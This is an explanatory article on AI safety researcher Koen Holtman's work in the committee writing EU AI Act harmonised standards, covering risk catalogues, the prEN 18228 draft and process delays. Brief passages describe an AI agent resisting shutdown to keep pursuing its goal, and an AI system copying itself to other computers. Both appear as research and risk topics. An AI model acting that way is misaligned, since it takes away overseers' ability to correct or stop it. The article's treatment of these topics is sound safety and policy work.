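# Koen Holtman and the European standards for the EU AI Act

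## What are the AI Act's harmonised standards, and who is Koen Holtman?

Koen Holtman is a systems architect and AI safety researcher. In November 2022 he joined the committee that writes technical standards for the European Union's AI Act. The Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, the last in August 2028. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and leaves most other AI systems alone. Companies can use the standards to find out what the detailed requirements mean for their engineers.

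### Outcomes in the law, methods in the standards

The detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are used in products or for purposes where a failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, inform users and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

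The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. Article 9, for example, requires the provider to reduce risks until the residual risk (what remains after the provider's countermeasures) "is judged to be acceptable". Article 8 adds that the provider must take account of the state of the art, meaning the generally acknowledged best current methods. Neither article sets out a method for judging whether the residual risk is acceptable. Hadrien Pouget first wrote an online guide to the subject, which Holtman and Tekla Emborg updated in 2025. In it, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) describe a division of labour in which legislators fix the outcome and technical experts write the methods into standards, revising them when the state of the art changes.

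The EU has made product law this way since 1985. Under the so-called New Approach, legislation sets only "essential requirements" and leaves the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. One advantage is that this keeps engineering methods out of legislation, where they would become outdated because laws take so long to pass. The AI Act took more than three years to go from its first draft in April 2021 to its final text in July 2024.

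A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. In its formal order, the *standardisation request*, the Commission sets out what the standards must cover and by when. The Commission *cites* a finished standard by listing it in the Official Journal of the EU, the gazette in which EU laws appear. Authorities and courts then presume that whoever follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Article 40 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, grants this *presumption of conformity* only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

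Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that a harmonised standard carries no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it, and that people in the field often get this wrong. Until then, even a technically excellent and widely used standard has no special legal status. Commission officials check a finished standard against the request and the text of the law because, as Smith notes, the standards organisations could in theory adopt something "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". The European Parliament or a member state can still object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the listing.

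This gap occurred with the first AI Act standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations that took on the Commission's request, adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Until then, even a company that followed every clause of the standard had no presumption of conformity.

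### What a cited standard is worth to a company

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted*). McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, leaving the final decision to a human recruiter does not by itself take the software off the list. The European Commission's similar example of a high-risk system is software that ranks jobseekers for an employment agency's caseworkers, who may rely on it heavily when they have a backlog of applications.

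The requirements for uses on this list apply from 2 December 2027. By then the company needs, among other things, a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for how it designs, tests, documents and maintains its product. Article 17 of the Act requires this system, and EN 18286 sets out how to build it. If a market surveillance authority (the regulator that polices products on sale) questions the company, the company can show that it followed EN 18286. The authority must then presume that the company meets Article 17, as far as EN 18286 covers that article, unless it can prove otherwise. The European Commission, in its published answers on AI standards, describes this as shifting the burden of proof onto public authorities.

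The company may also ignore EN 18286, because the standards are voluntary. It can interpret Article 17 with the help of lawyers, handbooks or industry guides. Pouget and colleagues point out that such material may come out earlier than a standard or suit a particular product better. Or it can use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, though the Commission ordered a new standard because it considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with Article 17. In either case, the company must document for itself how its procedures meet the law. Smith calls this a heavier burden of proof, with more flexibility in return. If the authority reads Article 17 differently, the company has only its own argument to rely on.

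For now the gain is narrow, because EN 18286 covers how the company organises its work. An applicant ranked near the bottom will care more about whether the ranking is biased, which falls mainly under the requirements on risk management and data. Those subjects had no cited standard as of the 21 October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, because one harmonised standard was out and the rest were still in development. So on bias, our company is in the same position as a provider that ignores the standards, even if it wants to follow them.

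### JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint technical committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission published its first draft of the Act. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, provides the secretariat. A national standards body is its country's member of CEN or CENELEC, and it appoints experts to the committee, comments on drafts and votes on them.

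The committee is unusually large. Its chair, Hallensleben (2025), in *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, counted about 200 experts working directly in JTC 21, from about 25 countries, and more than 1,000 others at national level. Hallensleben called this a record and put it down to the breadth of interests and applications and to the high profile of AI. The experts work in five groups:

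- WG1, the strategic advisory group
- WG2, on operational aspects
- WG3, on engineering aspects
- WG4, on foundational and societal aspects
- WG5, on cybersecurity

CEN and CENELEC do not pay the people who draft the standards. Many are paid by an employer or sponsor, but a code of conduct obliges them to "work for the net benefit of the European community" even when the sponsor would prefer something else. Slides from the committee's secretariat, included in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), list the many newcomers to standards drafting among the issues the secretariat had to manage.

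The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and wanted the European Commission to publish the 200 experts' affiliations. The Commission had already told the group that the responsible department held no documents showing them. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. They advise on the law and review drafts but do not write the standards. The committee has a task group to bring in under-represented interests, but without a list of affiliations, outsiders cannot easily check how well the group is doing this or how fair the complaint is.

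The committee's assignment covers ten subjects, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced a first request of May 2023 and kept the same scope. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, describes what most of the standards should contain.

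| Subject | Article of the Act | What the standards should help a provider do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test whether the measures work |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | Choose and check datasets, with attention to unwanted bias |
| Record keeping | 12 | Decide which events the system logs |
| Transparency | 13 | Explain the system's abilities, limits and performance to those who use it |
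| Human oversight | 14 | Select and test ways for people to control or override the system |
| Accuracy | 15 | Pick suitable measures and thresholds, and justify the choice |
| Robustness | 15 | Make the system cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Protect the system in proportion to its risks |
| Quality management | 17 | Organise development, documentation and monitoring after sale |
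| Conformity assessment | 43 | Check the system against the requirements before it goes on the market |

Most of these standards have to work across sectors, for software that ranks CVs as well as software in a power grid. The Joint Research Centre therefore expects them to set clear rules on how a provider chooses accuracy thresholds and countermeasures, and on what evidence must support the choice. It does not expect them to prescribe an accuracy threshold or a list of countermeasures for every system.

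### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

None of the ten subjects covers the duties of companies that make general-purpose AI models. These models, which include the large language models behind OpenAI's and Google's chatbots, can do many different tasks. Parliament and the governments of the member states added a separate chapter on them while negotiating the Act, with different duties from those for high-risk systems. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks including cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, began to enforce the chapter on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

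Instead of standards, these providers have a Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to meet their duties. In Hallensleben's comparison, harmonised standards cover all types of AI at a late stage, when a system is put to a particular use, while the Code covers generative AI at an early stage, when a developer builds the underlying model. National standards bodies have the final say over the standards, and the AI Office has the final say over the Code. Hallensleben's slide lists both as having a special status as paths to compliance "with legal certainty". The Commission and the European Parliament are more precise, saying that only a harmonised standard can bring the presumption of conformity. Article 40 would allow harmonised standards for general-purpose models too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any.

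Both regimes apply when a high-risk system is built on a general-purpose model. If our CV company bases its software on a larger firm's language model, the larger firm is responsible for the model under the general-purpose rules, and the CV company for the finished system under the high-risk rules. The CV company keeps its own duties even if the model's developer has signed the Code of Practice. The Joint Research Centre wants the high-risk standards to suit systems built this way too.

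### Holtman's background

Before joining JTC 21, Holtman worked in engineering and then researched dangers more speculative than biased CV rankings. The fullest biography, published with the Data Skeptic podcast interview *AGI Can Be Safe*, lists a PhD in software design from Eindhoven University of Technology, 20 years in industrial research and development, and 10 years in standards creation. A shorter biography from the Center for Data Innovation adds that Holtman was a systems architect at several industrial research organisations, deciding how the parts of large technical systems fit together. Neither biography names the earlier standards, so it is unclear how closely they related to AI or safety law. Still, many of Holtman's new colleagues had less than ten years of experience with standards of any kind.

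In May 2019 Holtman began independent, self-funded research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical future systems that could solve general problems at least as well as people. Much of this research concerns agents that accept correction and shutdown. An AI agent with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Holtman has worked on designs that remove this reason, for instance by having the agent plan as if the off switch did not work.

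Two of Holtman's comments on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, hint at how this interest could lead to a standards committee. In one, Holtman expected growth in research on making AI serve shared social values to come mostly from "demand pull", meaning laws and regulators that ban certain uses. In the other, Holtman rejected the assumption, common among people who worry about existential risk from AI, that work on fairness and on self-driving cars has little to teach them. Neither comment is about JTC 21, so they are weak evidence of why Holtman joined, but they make it less surprising that someone with this interest would work on its standards. Those standards are for high-risk systems, where fairness in hiring is a typical concern, while the Act deals with loss of human control in its chapter on general-purpose models.

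Holtman joined JTC 21 to work on its risk management standards six months before the Commission adopted its first standardisation request, while the Act was still a draft. The Commission could not supply affiliations for the committee's experts in general, but according to Holtman's forum profile, Holtman takes part in AI standardisation under the name of Holtman Systems Research, a research company in the Netherlands that Holtman founded. By 2025 Holtman had a second affiliation, and the guide by Pouget and colleagues introduces Holtman as "standards expert at the AI Standards Lab".

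## What has Holtman done in and around JTC 21?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked on a forum for case studies of standards. Holtman replied in a comment, "I am currently in the JTC21 committee," and described the AI Act as a law that "will regulate certain parts of the AI industry". The future tense suggests that Holtman wrote this before the Act entered into force in August 2024. In most of the comment, Holtman argues that experts who cannot agree on a test for safety can leave a system with no way to comply. Holtman did not say there which texts they were working on, and the best source for that is a trade union newsletter.

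### The style guide and the Risk Catalogue

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) tells unions, consumer groups and other outsiders what JTC 21 is doing through its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The May 2024 issue has a short item on a "style guide" by "Koen Holtman (NL)". The country code presumably means that Holtman came to the committee through the Dutch national standards body.

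The guide was for people who wanted to help with the risk management standard. WG2, the group on operational aspects, had met in Berlin for a full day that April and was close to agreeing on a table of contents. The main text was to contain requirements from Article 9 of the Act and others reflecting the state of the art. An annex, provisionally titled "Risk Catalogue", would describe the state of the art in more detail, listing sources of AI risk, the harms they could lead to and possible measures against them.

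The original proposal for the standard, published by BSI, the British national standards body, already included such lists, called "check lists for AI risk management". They were to be an informational resource and a non-exhaustive overview of the state of the art at the time of writing. So a provider could have used the annex to look for risks it had missed, but the annex would not have required it to adopt any particular measure.

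WG2 took some of its material from PLOT4ai, a library of AI threats designed by the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá. It also expected to borrow from existing ISO standards, such as those on risk management for medical devices. The rest had to come from contributors, and many of the committee's experts were new to standards and their jargon. Holtman's guide explained how to write an entry the committee could use.

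Holtman also designed the guide so that members of JTC 21 could share it freely with experts outside the committee. A member could send it to a university lab, for example, whose researchers would draft entries in the right form for the member to submit to JTC 21. Outsiders could then contribute without first persuading a national standards body to appoint them. This route was equally open to the staff of companies and charities, provided a member was willing to submit their text.

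ETUC described the guide without linking to it, and it does not seem to be public. The closest substitute is probably the work of the AI Standards Lab, a group that began as a project of Holtman's and wrote its entries using "an internal style guide document". That document may have been the same guide or an early version of it.

### The AI Standards Lab

The AI Standards Lab started in March 2023 as a pilot that Holtman led at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try AI safety research. By the following winter, it was advertising for two or three research analysts, at $25 to $35 an hour, to read the AI safety literature and turn it into text for JTC 21. Applicants did not have to live in the EU. The texts were to be "risk checklists" of risk sources, harms and risk management measures, the same three things WG2 wanted for its Risk Catalogue.

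Gil, a co-founder, describes the Lab as a US nonprofit with more than $1 million in funding. That includes a $200,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, according to the foundation Good Ventures. In its advertisement, the Lab promised contributions on the safe development and deployment of frontier AI systems, the most capable ones.

This did not fit well with JTC 21's assignment, which leaves out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. The Lab's texts could help with the committee's standard where a high-risk system contains a general-purpose model, or where both kinds of AI share a risk. Much of the rest was better suited to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Gil, a co-founder of the Lab, calls it "a key contributor" to the final Code, but does not separate Holtman's part from that of his colleagues.

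Holtman's name appears on one later public text, the June 2025 update of the guide by Pouget and colleagues.

### 109 risk sources and 83 measures

The Lab published its own catalogue, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, in October 2024. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues aimed to write self-contained passages that people drafting standards or codes could paste into their documents. Holtman is listed last of the six authors, but the last four are in random order, so his position doesn't indicate seniority.

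The catalogue uses four basic terms. *Harm* is damage or loss to people, property or the environment, and can come from a single event or a broader social development. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. A *risk source* is anything that can create risk, alone or in combination, including a person's failure to act. A *risk management measure* is a step meant to lower risk.

Each entry has a label, a title and a description in the style of a dictionary or introductory textbook. The description explains what the risk source or measure is, but not whether or when anyone should use a measure. The authors accept that a regulation has to cover that too, but wanted to keep the two discussions separate. This helps in a committee, because experts who disagree about which companies should pay for red teaming (simulated attacks to find a model's weaknesses) can still agree on a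 description of it. But the catalogue does not rank its entries, so a small company has to work out for itself which ones matter.

There are 109 entries labeled as risk sources and 83 labeled as measures. One of the 83 is mislabeled, since "Release strategy disagreement between developers" is clearly a problem. The group on societal impacts, which includes deepfakes and disinformation, has 14 risk sources and no measures, although some measures in other groups, such as watermarks for AI output, would help.

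On a poster about the same work, Gipiškis and colleagues name evaluation as an area that generally lacks measures, although it looks better covered, with 26 risk sources and 27 measures. This is probably because many of the 27 are themselves tests, and a test can miss a dangerous ability. The researchers count such false negatives among the greatest challenges in risk assessment, because a provider may wrongly conclude that it has done enough.

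Fifteen measures are labelled "experimental". This could matter legally, because the Commission's definition of the state of the art excludes research still at an experimental stage. Gipiškis and colleagues regard knowledge of all the risk sources they list as state of the art, but not the experimental measures. On this view, a provider should know, for example, that an AI system might copy itself to other computers, but the only measure listed with that risk, testing whether the system can do so, is experimental.

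The authors put the whole catalogue in the public domain. Anyone may copy or change the entries, with or without credit.

### One entry, worked through

One entry covers poor confidence calibration. Many AI models attach a probability to each prediction, and a model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right. For example, our CV company's software might mark 100 applicants as unsuitable, each with 90% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 90 of them are unsuitable and it has misjudged about 10. If only 60 are unsuitable, the software is overconfident and has misjudged 40 good applicants.

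The risk source is the gap between 90% and 60%. It leads to harm when a recruiter sees "90%", decides the CVs are not worth opening and rejects all 100 people.

The matching measure is to show users a calibrated confidence figure. The company could compare old predictions with the judgement of experienced recruiters, find that predictions marked "90%" were right only 60% of the time, and display 60% instead. The software would still misjudge the same 40 applicants, but the recruiter would now have a reason to read the CVs. A second measure is to estimate how unusual each input is, because models tend to be overconfident about rare cases. That could help an applicant with an unusual career path.

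Calibration helps much less with another entry, homogenisation. If many employers use software built on the same language model, they may all reject the same person for the same bad reason. The measures listed nearby are more diverse teams of data labellers, fairness audits and techniques to remove bias. Each can improve one provider's product, but none ensures that a different model also assesses the applicant.

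The catalogue also does not tell the company how large a gap is too large. That question belongs to the standard.

### The risk management standard in 2026

The committee held an internal ballot on a draft of the risk management standard in June 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, and an ETUC task force sent WG2 its comments. On 7 May 2026 the draft, now numbered prEN 18228, reached the enquiry stage, in which national bodies comment and vote.

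The risk standard was late by then. iTeh Standards' sales listing, *AI Risk Management*, gives February 2025 as the due date for this stage and 30 March 2027 as the publication date. If the Commission cites the standard as quickly as it cited EN 18286, which took about three months, and there are no further delays, our CV company will have about five months to use it before the high-risk requirements apply in December 2027.

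The draft has 71 pages and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights over an AI system's whole life cycle. Its vocabulary is close to that of the Lab's catalogue, with some differences:

| Term | Gipiškis and colleagues, 2024 | prEN 18228, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | The same |
| Where harm comes from | Risk source | Hazard |
| Harm | Damage or loss to people, property or the environment | Injury to health, or interference with fundamental rights |
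| Damage to property or the environment | Counts as harm in itself | Counts only if it can affect people's health or rights |

Under the draft, interference with a person's right is a harm even if the person never notices it. This matters in hiring, where applicants seldom learn why they were rejected.

The draft does not keep the name "Risk Catalogue". The closest part is Annex A, which gives examples of hazards and the harms they can cause. The annex is about five pages long, while the Lab's catalogue is more than 40, and its title does not mention measures. In Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's standards body lists a separate JTC 21 technical report in development, "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management". The report's title is almost the same as the name in BSI's proposal, so the committee seems to have moved the checklists into their own document.

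The move has a limited effect because the checklists were always meant as information. Annex A is also informative, which in standards means that it contains no requirements. But a company that buys only the standard will now get a much shorter list of things that can go wrong.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

Article 9 contains no method for judging whether residual risk is acceptable. The draft standard prEN 18228 requires providers to "establish objective criteria for risk acceptability" but sets no acceptable levels itself.

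In rough outline, the management of our CV company would adopt a policy on how to set criteria. The company would then decide, for example, how far the software may favour men over equally qualified women before the risk becomes unacceptable. It would identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compare the result with its criteria. If the risk is too high, it would change the software or add safeguards, and compare again. It would then judge all the remaining risks together, since many small risks can add up to a large one, and keep collecting information once the product is on sale.

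Two companies could follow these steps and still settle on different levels of acceptable risk. The draft limits their freedom somewhat by defining acceptable risk by "the current values of society" and by distinguishing absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from rights that can lawfully be limited under certain conditions. Companies must also keep records, which a regulator could ask to see. The argument for leaving the levels open is that the standard has to work across sectors and no single number would suit them all.

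An earlier, more ambitious version of the scope, listed by the German standards body DIN as *AI Risk Management*, included "methods that can be used to determine if a package of risk management measures" is good enough. The 2026 scope no longer has this sentence. The draft has chapters on testing and residual risk, so some of the methods may remain, but the provider now sets the criteria for what is good enough.

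Gipiškis and colleagues had expected something similar for general-purpose models. They thought the hardest step was arguably judging whether a risk is acceptable, because it combines technical and moral judgement. In older fields an engineer can sometimes look up a threshold in an approved standard, but they saw no such option for the newest AI. They also argued that a company's engineers and managers should find out what society accepts rather than settle the moral part alone. The draft takes a weaker position, describing consultation with affected people as useful when a provider sets its criteria.

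### Authorship of the draft

These similarities are poor evidence of Holtman's influence. The two definitions of risk match because both come from older texts. The Lab took its wording from the AI Act, and JTC 21 cites an ISO/IEC guide. Any two groups of safety engineers would probably use much the same vocabulary.

The draft doesn't help either, because its foreword lists only JTC 21 as the author. ETUC referred readers of its newsletter to the representatives of their national standards body for more detail on the committee's work. According to the European Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory raised the transparency rules of CEN and CENELEC with the Commission at a meeting in January 2025. Even full transparency about the final text might not show what Holtman contributed, because the Lab gave up any right to be credited for its entries.

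Anyone who buys the draft can compare Annex A with the Lab's catalogue line by line. A close match would suggest that the Lab's text had reached the committee, but it would not show that Holtman wrote or submitted the passage.

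## How does Holtman explain the making of a standard?

Holtman helped write a long guide to how European standards are made, by Pouget and colleagues, on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website. Pouget wrote the first version while working on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Holtman updated it in June 2025 with Emborg, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, which is a nonprofit concerned with the responsible development of AI. The three did not mark who wrote which sentence, so the guide's claims belong to all of them.

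By then Holtman had spent two and a half years in JTC 21, but much of the guide's timetable comes from press reports and the committee chair's public remarks. This is probably because confidentiality rules bar experts from revealing ongoing discussions or the contents of working drafts.

Pouget and colleagues divide the process into six steps: the Commission's request, drafting, enquiry, formal vote, publication, and finally the Commission's assessment and citation.

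### Request and drafting

The Commission first revises a draft request with the standards organisations and other stakeholders. Once the Commission and representatives of the EU governments have approved the request, CEN and CENELEC must formally accept or refuse it. Pouget and colleagues write that standards organisations usually accept, even when they doubt they can finish on time.

The first AI Act request set a deadline of 30 April 2025 for all ten subjects. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request, reported significant delays in September 2024 and missed the deadline. Missing it had no automatic consequences. In May 2025 the press reported that JTC 21 expected to finish most of the standards after August 2026. A month later the European Commission issued a replacement request with a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, which the committee also missed. The replacement request expires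 on 28 February 2027, a month before the planned publication of the risk management standard, so the Commission will presumably have to extend it.

In the second step, experts appointed by the national standards bodies write the text in working groups. A draft moves on when they agree unanimously or, failing that, by consensus. This can take a long time. In December 2025 the group drafting the risk management standard was still finishing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests", according to ETUC.

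The experts also try to reuse international standards, partly because a World Trade Organization agreement stops countries from using their own standards to block imports. Reuse saves work only where the international text fits the Act. JTC 21 could build on an international draft for logging, but it had to write its own standard for quality management.

European Commission officials can step in before a draft is finished. In February 2025, about a dozen of them reviewed every draft standard for the Act. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems were the level of detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Later that year, the team working on cybersecurity began a comprehensive rewrite after another Commission review.

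### A disputed clause in enquiry

To take an invented example, if the draft standard on bias required providers to retest their systems every six months, our CV company would have to check twice a year whether its software treats men and women alike.

The draft goes to enquiry, and the national standards bodies collect comments. Anyone in a member country can comment, even if they don't belong to the national body. One country wants monthly tests, because the mix of applicants changes quickly. Another wants to delete the clause, because small companies cannot afford the tests. Pouget and colleagues write that such conflicts are not uncommon and that the experts in the working group have to settle them.

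The experts could compromise, for example by requiring a new test whenever the software or the mix of applicants changes significantly. Neither country would get what it asked for, but both may be able to accept the result.

The experts could also keep the six months and reject both comments. This is risky because the national bodies next hold a formal vote to accept or reject the whole revised text. A country whose comment was plainly rejected may vote "no", and a "no" can lead to another round of drafting and another vote. Countries that vote "yes" may still attach comments, but only to propose minor edits, so they could no longer ask for monthly tests.

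Or the experts could drop the clause. This may be the quickest way to a "yes", but the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission requested. Our company would have to decide for itself how often to retest, without a presumption of conformity on that point. If the reaction to the whole draft is very negative, the group may have to rewrite large parts of it and hold a second enquiry.

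JTC 21, which was behind schedule, dropped the Risk Catalogue from the risk management standard. Holtman had written the style guide for the catalogue. According to ETUC, the working group set the contributions to it aside to speed up the standard and planned to return to them in a separate project in 2026. ETUC mentions no dispute about the content.

Willy Tadema, a JTC 21 expert who works for the Dutch government, says in *Compliance You Cannot Demonstrate Is Compliance You Do Not Have* that nearly 400 experts contributed to EN 18286, the quality management standard, and resolved more than 4,000 comments by consensus.

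### Publication and citation

After a successful vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Most standards cost money, and when Pouget and colleagues updated their guide, it was unclear how a recent court case would affect this income. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The European Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, and that the ruling therefore gives nobody a right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions.

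In the last step, the Commission checks the standard before citing it. For some other laws the Commission hires consultants for this check, but for AI it relies on its own staff. They use a checklist that CEN and CENELEC have agreed to. For example, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people must be able to reproduce the tests.

This step has changed since the guide came out. Pouget and colleagues describe a final assessment after publication, with preliminary feedback during drafting. In November 2025 the Commission told JTC 21 that it would also carry out the eligibility check on every requested standard before enquiry. Problems are easier to fix then, although the enquiry can still change a text that has passed the check.

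If a finished standard fails, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, under Article 41 of the Act. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any, but would reconsider if the standards proved inadequate. In the meantime, it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Who can afford to take part

The process is open to many kinds of people, but the experts are unpaid and also need money for travel and, typically, a fee to join their national committee. A large technology company can cover these costs more easily than a charity or an academic can. Pouget and colleagues report the criticism that well-resourced technology companies dominate as a result, that meetings are held in private, and that people acting in bad faith can exploit the rules. They do not say how far they agree, and they note that some stakeholders in a 2023 Commission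 consultation thought the system worked well.

There is some public money. The European Commission gives the consumer organisation ANEC about €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, for work on all kinds of standards. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the fellowship programme StandICT.eu has also paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts in digital standards. That is roughly €8,000 each, which is little for work that takes years.

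Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, think that money is only part of the problem. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they consider the process suitable for making products work together and for basic health and safety. They would take standard-setting away from the standards organisations where a provider's interests conflict with other people's, or where the need for safeguards is politically contested. In those cases, the Commission would oversee the drafting of common specifications in a more open process. Ranking job applicants would surely be one such case, because an employer's interest in cheap screening can conflict with an applicant's right to equal treatment.

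Yeung saw the missed deadline of August 2025 as a chance to switch to specifications written by the Commission. The Commission did not switch, and told the Ombudsman that it valued the standards process for reflecting the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. Switching might not have saved time either, because the Commission blames the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, which it would also have needed to write its own specifications.

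Corporate Europe Observatory proposed a smaller change in its complaint to the Ombudsman. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies that set their own procedures, and that publishing their working documents would harm their commercial interests. It also objected that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems, whose knowledge the committee needs. CEN and CENELEC pointed to the committee's website and newsletter, and said they had informed the public more than was customary.

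On the complaint of industry dominance, the Commission cited a survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the complaint, but the results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered or who counted as independent. The independents might include consultants with technology companies as clients. A headcount is also a poor guide to who has the time to write the drafts.

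In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that important issues remained. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations for more openness.

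### The shortcuts of October 2025

Four months after Holtman and Emborg updated the guide, CEN and CENELEC changed two of its six steps. Their technical boards met on 14–16 October 2025 and agreed on measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the package:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them for information and final comments.
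- A standard with a positive enquiry result would skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version.

In the process that Pouget and colleagues describe, the experts have to take a country's comment seriously because the country can vote "no" later. Without a formal vote, the country has to use its vote in the enquiry, before it knows how the experts will answer. If the enquiry result is positive anyway, the six months in our retesting clause stay in the standard until the next version.

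Leaders of several of the standards projects objected within days. They asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process and argued that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said every draft would still go through a public enquiry. The Commission supported them. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes a tension between moving quickly and producing sound standards with broad agreement.

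The boards tried to solve the problem with fewer people. Many of the stakeholders whom Pouget and colleagues describe instead wanted more funding so that more experts could take part, partly to finish the work within a reasonable time. The boards' choice is understandable for a late committee, because a small group can start at once, while newcomers need training. The risk management standard is still due about three months after the boards' target, though the delay might have been even longer without the measures.

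### New dates for the high-risk duties

With the standards this late, the EU postponed the duties. Pouget and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the Commission was considering a delay. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the member states' governments chose fixed dates instead. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons for the delay.

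Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will now start then even if the standards are not ready. A type of system already on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting the duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. For example, if our CV company launches its software in November 2027, it can keep selling that version.

Readers of the guide should therefore correct several dates, some of which were already inconsistent in 2025:

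| Subject | In the guide | In the official texts |
|---|---|---|
| First standardisation request | 2021 in the summary, May 2023 in the timeline | 22 May 2023 |
| Request of June 2025 | Number C(2023)3215 | Number C(2025)3871, which repealed C(2023)3215 |
| Duties for listed uses, such as hiring | October 2026 in the text, 2 August 2026 in the timeline | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
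| Duties for AI in products under EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### The standards so far

ETUC published the committee's plans in December 2025, and Portail Qualité listed the committee's major projects in July 2026. One standard for the Act was published between those dates.

| Subject | Plan in December 2025 | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Enquiry until 22 January 2026 | Published, then cited in October |
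| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Finish the draft by mid-December | In development, enquiry opened in May |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229) | One draft, enquiry from 23 January 2026 | Three separate drafts in development |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry from 11 February 2026 | Not listed among the major projects |
| Datasets (prEN 18284) and bias (prEN 18283) | Working drafts by early 2026 | In development |
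| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Rewritten draft before Christmas | In development |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | Enquiry by February 2026 | In development |

EN 18286 requires a provider to explain how it will show that each of its high-risk systems complies with the Act, and to keep the evidence for as long as the system is in use. Tadema says companies often struggle more with proving they did the work than with doing it. When our CV company decides its software is fair enough to sell, it needs to record the test results, the decision and the person responsible for it.

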